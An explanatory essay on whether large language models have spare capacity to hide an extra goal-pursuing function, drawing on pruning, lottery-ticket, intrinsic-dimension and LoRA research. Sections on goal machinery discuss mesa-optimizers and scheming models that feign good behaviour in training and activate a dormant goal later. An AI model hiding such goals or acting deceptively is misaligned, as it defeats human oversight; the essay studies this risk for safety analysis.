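# Spare capacity in large neural networks and the cost of carrying extra functions

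## The question and what capacity means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure starts with random values and changes them little by little until the network does well at a measured task. For large language models, the first and longest stage of training uses a single task, predicting the next piece of a text.

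The largest of these networks have more than a trillion parameters, and they seem to have spare capacity. Researchers can delete many of the parameters (called pruning) with little harm to the predictions, and they can teach a trained network new behaviour by adjusting very few numbers.

Suppose a network has learned only to predict. Its task has one best set of answers, which a real network approaches but does not reach. Could the network also contain some computation for pursuing a goal, one that selects outputs for their effect on the world? If so, how much predictive accuracy would it lose? Researchers disagree, partly because they mean different things by a network's capacity.

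### How a predictor computes and learns

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, write one layer as two steps. The layer multiplies the incoming list x by a grid of parameters W, so that each result is a weighted sum of the inputs, and then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each result separately. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which gives h = ReLU(Wx). The numbers in h are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. A network can run short of either activations or parameters while having enough of the other.

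The last layer yields a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Log loss scores those probabilities by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats.

If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, a network that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats on every toss. A network that gives heads 0.6 has a loss of 0.511 when heads comes up and 0.916 when tails does, an average of 0.714. This bias towards heads raises the average loss by 0.020 nats per toss, and an equal bias towards tails raises it by the same amount. The lowest possible average loss is therefore positive, and only a probability of 0.5 achieves it.

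In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base part of a proposal for safer AI on a training objective with a single optimum. Their predictor, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true given some context, and it would approach the optimum as computing power grows. They note that the optimum is not unique for questions that assume something of probability zero, because these have no defined answer and any number would satisfy the objective. Even where the answers are unique, many different parameter settings can produce them, so a perfect score would not show what else the network computes.

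Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, the procedure calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a sample of text. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Gradient descent on its own neither makes nor undoes a change that leaves the loss exactly the same, because the loss has no slope in that direction.

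### Four meanings of capacity

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of one branch of the field, lists seven quantities that researchers call capacity. Four broader meanings are enough to sort out the dispute over goal machinery.

The most literal meaning of capacity is storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memory. A token to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a fall in log loss converts directly into bits stored. As the dataset grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in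 a parameter hold nothing this test could recover. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, about two thousand times that capacity. Text can be compressed, but by far less than a factor of two thousand.

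Storage does not look idle in bigger networks either. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. Even at 1.6 trillion, a model could not reliably name the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Newer models fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but Li found no such trend for obscure facts. Goal machinery would presumably resemble a skill more than a list of facts, so it could need fewer parameters as training methods improve.

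Capacity can also mean the number of features that a layer can represent. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. These directions can overlap, which researchers call superposition, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, and in theory far more. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a result that m features can need as few as log m neurons, up to a constant factor, if only a few of the features are active at once.

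Computing with features takes many more neurons and parameters. Adler and Shavit proved lower bounds for tasks such as computing m pairwise ANDs, each true when two particular features are present together. The network needs at least on the order of m log m parameters and √(m log m) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, so the number of parameters limits the number of functions. Shi and colleagues caution that this bound applies to an architecture that can compute any member of a large family of functions, depending on its parameter settings. They note that one particular function may need far fewer neurons and parameters.

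The remaining meaning is economic: how much loss would one more parameter save? *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. E is the loss that no predictor can avoid (0.693 in the coin example). The middle term is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from finite data. Differentiating with respect to N shows that one more parameter lowers the loss by about αA/N^(α+1), which shrinks as the network grows but never reaches zero.

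That last property follows from the choice of a power law, though. The formula also compares networks that researchers trained separately at different sizes, so it doesn't imply that every parameter in one finished network is useful. Scaling laws can therefore hold even when pruning succeeds.

People who think a network could carry an extra function with almost no loss of accuracy rely mostly on the vast number of features it can represent and the tiny share of its parameters or stored bits that a goal would occupy. Those who expect a larger loss rely on the marginal value of a parameter, and also point to the limits on computation and the many facts the network has yet to store. An argument that starts from how many features a network can represent and concludes that it can compute another function with no loss uses "capacity" in two different senses.

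### The parts of goal machinery

Most of this debate uses the definition of a learned optimizer from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under that definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The objective of the inner search can differ from the loss used to train the network.

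Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to describe the network itself in terms of the algorithm it runs, and they warn against picturing a separate agent inside it. Likewise, "goal machinery" covers any computation that selects outputs for their effect on the world, by explicit search or otherwise, and it need not have its own block of parameters separate from those used for prediction.

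Such machinery would need to represent the goal, do some planning, detect when to act, and influence the output. A good predictor already has some of these abilities to a greater degree than others.

The goal itself seems to need few parameters. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on systems that might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, gives a rough estimate. A capable network already has concepts for most things that anyone could want, so a goal may need only a pointer to one of them. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts. At one parameter per bit, the label would take 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Even storing a concept like honesty from scratch would take at most about a million parameters, assuming that 1% of such a network holds at least 10,000 concepts of that complexity.

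These figures compare two goal-directed systems with different goals. Both already have what *Scheming AIs* calls a "goal-achieving engine". A pure predictor may not have one, in which case the capacity needed to specify a goal is a poor guide to the capacity needed for the engine and goal together.

Much therefore depends on whether the network already models planning. A network that predicts the writing of people who negotiate, plot or play chess probably has to model planning to some degree, and goal machinery could reuse parts of that model. It might also need to reason about the training process and about whether deception would be worthwhile, and Carlsmith allows that such reasoning could take additional parameters.

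Machinery that stayed inactive during training would also need a test for when to activate. The test could reuse features the predictor already has, such as the date or the type of document. But it has to be correct on every input, including the vast number of training tokens on which the machinery should stay inactive, and each false alarm would disturb a prediction.

Finally, the result has to reach the output and change the probabilities. If this moves a prediction on training text away from the best answer, it raises the log loss, however little capacity the function uses. In the coin example, a shift from 0.5 to 0.6 raised the loss by 0.020 nats each time. A function that never acts on training text doesn't raise the loss this way, but it still uses capacity.

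Dividing the machinery into parts assumes that the parts are separable. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, where the goal and the engine can be easily separated, from a "messy" kind, where goals blur into the heuristics and patterns of attention that also make the system capable. In the messy case, nobody could count the parameters that belong to the goal alone.

### Two hypotheses

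The spare-room hypothesis is that a trained network has parameters or directions that contribute almost nothing to prediction, and that an extra function can use them with almost no effect on the loss. The function would mostly reuse computations that prediction already requires.

The displacement hypothesis holds that all of a network's capacity contributes to prediction, so adding another function makes some predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues argue that this applies to Scientist AI. They say the network is always short of computation, so an additional task such as planning a takeover would come "at the expense of less precise predictions somewhere else". They offer this as reasoning and do not estimate the size of the effect.

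Scherlis and colleagues formalize the idea by defining a feature's capacity as the fraction of one dimension that the network gives it. These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the lowest possible loss, every feature with a partial share has the same marginal value, λ, which is the rate at which extra capacity for that feature would lower the loss. Features whose marginal value is above λ even at full capacity get a whole dimension, and features whose marginal value is below λ even at zero capacity get nothing. Such a network has no unused capacity, so an extra function that took a small share c would raise the loss by about λc.

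The derivation assumes that extra capacity always helps and that training has found the optimum, and a real network may satisfy neither condition. In a large network, λ could also be so small that the two hypotheses have almost no measurable differences. Gradient descent might still act on a slope that small, given enough steps.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a non-agentic predictor would be safe at the exact minimum of its loss. Training yields predictors that fall short of that minimum, so the paper has to argue separately that dangerous ones are rare at every level of loss. If machinery for pursuing goals takes up capacity that a predictor needs for prediction, high accuracy is some evidence that the predictor has no such machinery. If the machinery takes up almost none of that capacity, accuracy is very little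 evidence, and the case for safety has to rest on something else.

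## What pruning removes and what it costs

Much of the support for the spare-room hypothesis comes from pruning. If a network predicts as well as before after losing a fifth of its parameters, that suggests another function could have used them. But the network may have lost something that the tests don't measure, or the remaining parameters may have taken over what the removed ones did.

### Choosing what to remove

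Removing a parameter means setting it to zero and holding it there. A large network has too many possible combinations of removals to try them all, so researchers score each parameter and remove those with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's absolute value. Setting a small weight to zero barely changes the activations unless the inputs it multiplies are unusually large.

A small weight can still matter if the loss is very sensitive to it. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, trace the alternative to Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989 that scores a weight by the estimated rise in loss if it were gone. The estimate starts from the effect of changing one weight by a small amount δ:

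ΔL ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and h is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Once training has settled, g is close to zero. Removing a weight of size w means δ = −w, which leaves

ΔL ≈ ½hw²

Removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.004 adds about ½ × 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.0005 nats to the loss. Removing a weight of 0.05 with a curvature of 4 adds about 0.005 nats, ten times as much, but pruning by size would remove this weight first because it is smaller.

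The formula also treats each weight as if the others stayed fixed. Suppose two weights multiply the same input, so only their sum matters, and the best sum is 1. The extra loss is then ½a(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² for some constant a. If both weights are 0.5, removing one adds a/8, but retraining can eliminate this extra loss by raising the other weight to 1. Removing both adds a/2, which retraining cannot reduce. The pair therefore has one spare parameter, even though both weights were in use. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor from 1993, accounts for such adjustments when it scores a weight.

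Calculating curvatures for billions of parameters takes a lot of computation, so pruning methods for language models use substitutes that need less. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. SparseGPT removes weights in a single pass and adjusts the remaining ones so that each block's output changes as little as possible.

A score ranks the parameters but doesn't determine how many can be removed. Wang and colleagues propose a general rule for this. It divides each score by the total to get shares ω₁, ω₂ and so on, then keeps the top N_eff parameters, rounded down, where N_eff = 1/Σωᵢ². If the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.36 and N_eff is 2.8, so the rule keeps two parameters. Across several small image classifiers and the heads of GPT-2, an early language model, performance began to fall at about this threshold. One image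 classifier's loss even improved, from 0.423 to 0.318, with 59% of its parameters removed.

N_eff measures only how unequal the scores are, not how much capacity the network uses. Weights often follow a normal distribution before training. Scoring them by size then makes N_eff about 2/π, or 64%, of the total, so the rule would discard 36% of the weights before the network had learned anything.

### Weights, neurons, heads and layers

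Most language models are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block of neurons, which processes each position separately. In LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, a neuron has about 12,000 weights, a head about two million and a layer about 200 million.

Pruning individual weights is the most selective method, so it can usually remove more of a network before performance suffers. It does little to speed up the network on ordinary hardware, because the removed weights stay in the weight matrices as zeros. Removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers leaves fewer or smaller matrices, which makes the network faster, but it removes useful weights along with useless ones.

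Whole layers are the crudest unit to prune. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, looked for layers that receive very similar activations and removed some of them without retraining. Removing 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.2 to 27.9. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log loss, so the log loss rose by ln(27.9/6.2), or 1.5 nats per token. Three rival methods did worse. The size of this increase supports Yun and colleagues' point that layers with similar activations do not necessarily perform the same function.

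Retraining after pruning recovers much of the lost accuracy, especially when the pruning is done in small steps. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut Llama3-8B to about five billion parameters. When they made the whole cut at once and then trained the model on worked maths problems, it solved 44.6% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Alternating small cuts with training brought this to 52.5%, against 54.7% for the intact model. Gemma2-9B solved 58.7% after a single cut and 70.6% after gradual cuts, against 70.0% when intact.

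These comparisons favor the pruned models because each had 12 to 20 hours of extra training on mathematics, the skill under test, and the intact models had none. Retraining also makes the scores weaker evidence of spare capacity. As with the pair of weights above, a recovered score may mean that the missing parameters did nothing, or that retraining adjusted other parameters to replace them.

### Lottery tickets

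If a pruned network can work well, it seems wasteful to train a large one. Yet small, sparse networks trained from scratch usually learn more slowly and end up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found exceptions with the following procedure:

1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
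4. Reset ("rewind") the survivors to their saved initial values.
5. Train this smaller network, and repeat from step 3.

A winning ticket is a subnetwork that matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the share of weights removed after i rounds as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the share of the remaining weights removed in each round. At 20% a round, fifteen rounds leave 3.5% of the weights.

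Frankle and Carbin pruned a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values, and retrained it. The network learned fastest with 21% of its weights and still matched the original with 3.6%. Its accuracy fell below the original's only at 2.9%. When they kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values, accuracy fell below the original's at 21%. The starting values therefore mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

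The procedure was less reliable on larger networks. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million parameters, it found no tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) unless the rate rose gradually from zero. With that change, it found tickets as small as 1.5% of the weights. On ResNet-18, the procedure failed at the usual rate even with the gradual increase. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the subnetworks of ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for randomly chosen ones, and fell 2.4 points short of the full network.

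Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced the failures to the randomness of training. They trained two copies of a network from the same point with the data in different orders, then tested blends of the two sets of final weights. If the blends make many more errors than either copy, the two runs have reached different solutions. Only their smallest network passed this test when the copies were made at the start of training. ResNet-20, a small image network, passed when the copies were made after 3% of training, and ResNet-50 after 20%. Rewinding the remaining weights to their values at such an early point, instead of to their initial values, produced subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy. For larger networks, the original claim therefore applies to weights from shortly after training begins instead of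 the initial weights.

All of these tickets came from networks that had already been trained. For this reason, Frankle calls the search retroactive in his doctoral thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes efficiently finding equally accurate tickets near the start of training as still an open problem.

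Much of what training produced also lies in the choice of which weights to keep. In the digit network, specifying which 3.6% of the weights survive takes about 60,000 bits, or six bits per surviving weight. An extreme case is a "strong" ticket, which needs no weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a large network with random weights that contained a subnetwork matching a smaller, trained network on ImageNet. A large enough random network contains subnetworks for almost any function, so finding one is very little evidence of what the full network was computing before someone chose which weights to keep.

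Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found that the tickets in their small artificial networks preserved places where features already lay close to their final positions and interfered little with one another. A larger network starts with more such places. This fits a conjecture that Frankle and Carbin made but did not test, that training finds a well-placed subnetwork and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. On this account, the surplus parameters help the network learn and become spare only afterwards.

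A winning ticket shows that the trained network's function fits into far fewer parameters than the network had. It is doubtful how far this applies to language models, because the tasks differ so much. Nearly all the digit networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they had nothing left to fit with extra capacity. Language models never reach that point, and even those with more than a trillion parameters lack many obscure facts. Pretrained language models can, however, adapt in many interchangeable ways. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that random subsets of their parameters are enough for later reinforcement learning.

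### What language models lose

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, pruned several models without changing the original weights. They attached a multiplier mₖ to the output of every head and neuron, so that a block's output became Σmₖfₖ(x), where fₖ(x) is component k's contribution. All multipliers started at 1. They then trained only the multipliers on 30 million tokens of educational web text, with a penalty that drove a set share of them to zero. They removed the components whose multipliers reached zero and kept the others at their new scale.

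The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, with nine tests for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and seven for the older LLaMA models. The last two columns show the increase in log loss on Wikipedia text, converted from perplexity and measured in nats per token. The percentages are of heads and neurons, not parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | 20% removed | 50% removed | Added loss at 20% | Added loss at 50% |
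|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.12 | 71.09 | 66.48 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.61 | 70.67 | 58.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.04 | 65.89 | 51.82 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.38 | 62.99 | 47.63 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA-13B | 68.79 | 66.89 | 62.14 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-7B | 65.96 | 64.13 | 56.07 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Larger models lose less accuracy when pruned. With half its components removed, Qwen3-32B lost about 15% of its above-chance accuracy on the nine Qwen3 tests (guessing would score about 36%), while Qwen3-4B lost about 60%. If the trend continues, an even larger share of the components in frontier-scale models is unnecessary for these tests.

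The averages also hide larger losses on individual tests. At 20% removal, Qwen3-32B's average score fell by only one point, but its score on MathQA, a set of maths questions, fell from 58.3 to 52.3. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 72.9 to 75.4. At 50% removal, its MathQA score was 37.8, compared with 20 for guessing.

The negative numbers in the table more likely come from fitting the multipliers to web text than from removing a fifth of the model that was worse than useless. Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 models further to act as assistants, which probably left them poorly tuned to plain text. Fitting the multipliers would have tuned the pruned models back to it, while the intact models had no such adjustment.

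The LLaMA models are a cleaner test because they had only pretraining. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's heads and neurons lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points and raised its log loss by 0.19 nats, about twice the 0.09-nat difference between the intact 7B and 13B models. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is less sensitive than log loss because the right answer's probability can fall without changing the score, as long as it stays above those of the wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues fitted the multipliers, accuracy likewise stopped improving after about 10 million tokens, while perplexity kept falling up to 60 million.

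Specialised models seem to tolerate less pruning, or at least to show a clearer limit. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and code, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the target task than on ordinary questions and dialogue, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every layer. The 7B maths model's score on GSM8K fell from 94.5% to 92.2% with 10% of its neurons removed, to 85.7% with 20% removed and to 57.9% with 35% removed. They place the start of the steep decline at 15 to 20%. The smaller code model declined steeply from the first cut, dropping from 62.8% to 47.6% with 5% of its neurons removed.

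Reversing the order and removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task made performance collapse completely. Accuracy did not reflect all the damage from pruning in the original order. At 30% removal, the 7B maths model still got 68.7% of the problems right, but 99.7% of its outputs became repetitive or failed to stop, often after giving the correct answer. Fine-tuning repaired part of the damage, and at 35% removal it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 73.8%.

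### How much a sparse network is worth

The LLaMA results allow a rough comparison between pruned and dense (unpruned) networks of different sizes. With a fifth of its heads and neurons removed, LLaMA-13B has roughly ten billion parameters and a perplexity of 12.71. By this measure, it performs slightly worse than the intact LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and a perplexity of 12.62. Retraining the remaining parameters would improve the pruned model's performance.

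Networks that become sparse during a full training run do much better. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained vision and language transformers this way and fitted a formula for their loss. A given level of sparsity had the same effect on loss as multiplying the number of nonzero parameters by a constant greater than one. A sparse network therefore does better than a dense one with the same number of nonzero parameters. It still does worse than the full network it came from, so the removed parameters were of some use on large datasets.

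Slack may also depend on how long a network has trained. One way to measure slack is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If the loss barely changes, the network had little need for the weights' exact values. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted formulas to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. Rounding after training did more harm to models trained on more tokens and less harm to models with more parameters. Past some point, more training made the rounded model worse. Longer training apparently stores more in each weight, so an estimate of slack from a lightly trained network will be too high for a heavily trained one.

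Pruning results are less clear on whether more training uses up spare capacity. Meta trained LLaMA-2-7B on twice as many tokens as LLaMA-7B, and Huang and colleagues pruned both. Removing 20% of each model added 0.17 nats to the newer model's loss and 0.19 to the older one's. Removing 50% added 0.77 and 0.75, respectively. Doubling the training made no obvious difference, though the two models also differ in other ways. The Qwen3 models each trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the smaller ones had far more text per parameter. These also lost more accuracy when pruned. This is consistent with training using up spare capacity, though small models might be fragile for other reasons.

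### Removable and unused

A component counts as removable if the network does about as well without it on some set of tests, but it is unused only if it contributes nothing on any input. A removable component can still be important for verbatim memorisation, the ability of a language model to recite passages from its training text.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. This removed 729 heads, and perplexity on separate text from the same collection improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random raised perplexity to 147.

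Before pruning, the model could recite 5,540 sequences from its training data, meaning that it continued the first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. Afterwards it could recite 473, a fall of 91.5%. By this measure, two other models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, lost more than 80% of their recitations, and their perplexity also improved slightly. Although the removed heads had not helped to predict the Wikipedia text, they had helped to predict certain passages of the training data, which is what training rewards.

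The model lost less of its memory than the fall in recitations suggests. A single wrong token spoils a recitation, so if each token independently had a 7.4% chance of being wrong, the model would recite only 8.5% of 32-token sequences correctly. The damage fell mostly on memorised text, but the fall in recitations alone can't show this, because general damage to the network could also cause it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro therefore provide more direct evidence by measuring the gap between the top-scoring token and the runner-up, using the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. In GPT-2-XL, the average gap halved on memorised passages, from 7.7 to 3.9, but fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 on others. They did not establish which mechanism in the heads was responsible, and they tested prediction on only two collections of text.

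Pruning can remove any rarely needed function in the same way. Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.000005 nats, far too little for a benchmark to detect. WikiText-2, a common test set of Wikipedia text, has only about 250,000 words, so it might not contain a single token that needs the circuit. Some pruning methods preferentially remove rarely used parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. When Huang and colleagues pruned one such model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, their method cut most heavily from the experts that the router seldom chose.

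Researchers could prune a dormant function that does nothing for prediction, or a circuit for an obscure language, without visible harm, just as they could prune an empty part of the network. The share they can prune this way is therefore a poor estimate of the share that is empty, and it is usually too high.

Pruning can also miss spare capacity, because it tests parameters one at a time or in fixed blocks. In the example of the two weights with a fixed sum, removing either one does harm if the other stays the same, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. A large network could have many such flat directions, each involving many weights, without having a single weight that could be removed without harm.

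## How few adjustable numbers a new behaviour needs

Pruning looks for weights that a network can do without. Another way to measure spare capacity is to keep every weight but let training change them only together, along a few fixed directions. If training still succeeds, the task needs few independent adjustments, however many weights the network has.

### Training inside a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave a network D random starting weights, θ₀, and froze them. They also drew a random matrix P, with D rows and d columns, and froze that too. Training could change only a short list z of d numbers, which set the network's weights through

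θ = θ₀ + Pz

Changing one number in z moves all the weights at once, in proportions that P fixes. Li and colleagues repeated the training with increasing values of d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. The smallest d that reaches this level is the task's intrinsic dimension.

In the earlier example, two weights must sum to 1. If they start at 0.2 and 0.3, and P is the single column (0.6, 0.8), the weights become 0.2 + 0.6z and 0.3 + 0.8z. Their sum is 0.5 + 1.4z, which equals 1 when z is about 0.357. Almost any other random column would also work, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, even though both weights change.

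Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on, which makes ten conditions. The solutions form a 990-dimensional space, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions left over, 1,000 − 990 = 10. Mathematicians call this difference the co-dimension of the solution set, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases a general definition of intrinsic dimension on it.

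This example is the simplest case of the spare-room hypothesis. A second function could add ten more independent conditions on the same 1,000 parameters, and training could still satisfy all twenty exactly. Neither function would get worse until there were more conditions than parameters.

Some results from real networks looked similar. A network with 199,210 weights learned to classify handwritten digits with only 750 trained numbers. Across 20 such networks, the parameter count varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Li and colleagues concluded that each extra parameter added one more redundant direction. A network with a million weights learned to play the video game Pong from the screen image with about 6,000 trained numbers.

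Other tasks left much less spare capacity. A network with 1.25 million weights needed more than 500,000 adjustable numbers to learn ImageNet. When the digit images had random labels, so that the network had to memorise each one, it needed 190,000, or 3.8 per image. A language model has to store many separate facts, so it is more like the network that memorised random labels than the one that learned real digits.

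Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold partly because the dimension needed to match full performance was unstable and sometimes came close to D. Many directions that look redundant at 90% may therefore contribute to the last 10% of performance. The dispute about frontier-scale predictors concerns far smaller differences in loss.

### Starting from a trained network

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) ran the experiment from pretrained weights instead of random ones. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. The threshold was again 90% of full performance, which is lenient for yes-or-no questions because a model that reaches 91% with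 full training has to reach only 82%.

RoBERTa-Base, with 125 million parameters, needed 896 adjustable numbers for each task. Across a larger set of models, bigger ones generally needed fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and, every 10,000 steps, measured how many adjustable numbers it needed for each task. The count kept falling, although pretraining never used those tasks.

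In the digit networks, which started from random weights, size made almost no difference to how many adjustable numbers were needed. The decline in pretrained models therefore probably comes from what they learned in pretraining. A better starting network already contains more of the solution, so it needs fewer adjustable numbers to learn the rest.

### Low-rank adaptation

Random slices are awkward in large models, because P is enormous. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a more practical restriction called low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

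W = W₀ + BA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank of the update. Training adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, an attention matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million weights. A rank-one update to it has 24,576 numbers, or 0.016% as many.

At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the update adds b(a·x) to the matrix's output for an input x. This moves the output along the direction b in proportion to how far x points along the direction a. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a task. At rank four, with updates to two kinds of attention matrix, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

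### Thirteen numbers for mathematics

Even at rank one, updating every layer of a large model takes millions of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to use far fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two strongest pairs of input and output directions in each weight matrix. It then changes how the matrix combines them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

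V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ their strengths. The small matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. The update only remixes a matrix's strongest existing input and output directions, so it cannot add new ones.

One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and training made those with the correct final answer more likely. Training only 13 numbers raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%.

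The size of that gain is uncertain. In another comparison, which uses other researchers' baseline, the same untrained model scores 88.2%, and adjusting 13 numbers raises this to 91.8%. Differences in prompting or required answer format probably explain much of the gap between the two baselines, and perhaps much of the larger gain.

Averaged over six tests with harder problems, the 7B model scored 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with every parameter trained. Training 13 numbers gave two thirds of the improvement from full training. In the 3B version, training 16 numbers gave less than a third of the improvement from full training. Morris and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks.

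At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to describe how to solve maths problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored in the model and training had to change only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. They also mention that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to perform equally well.

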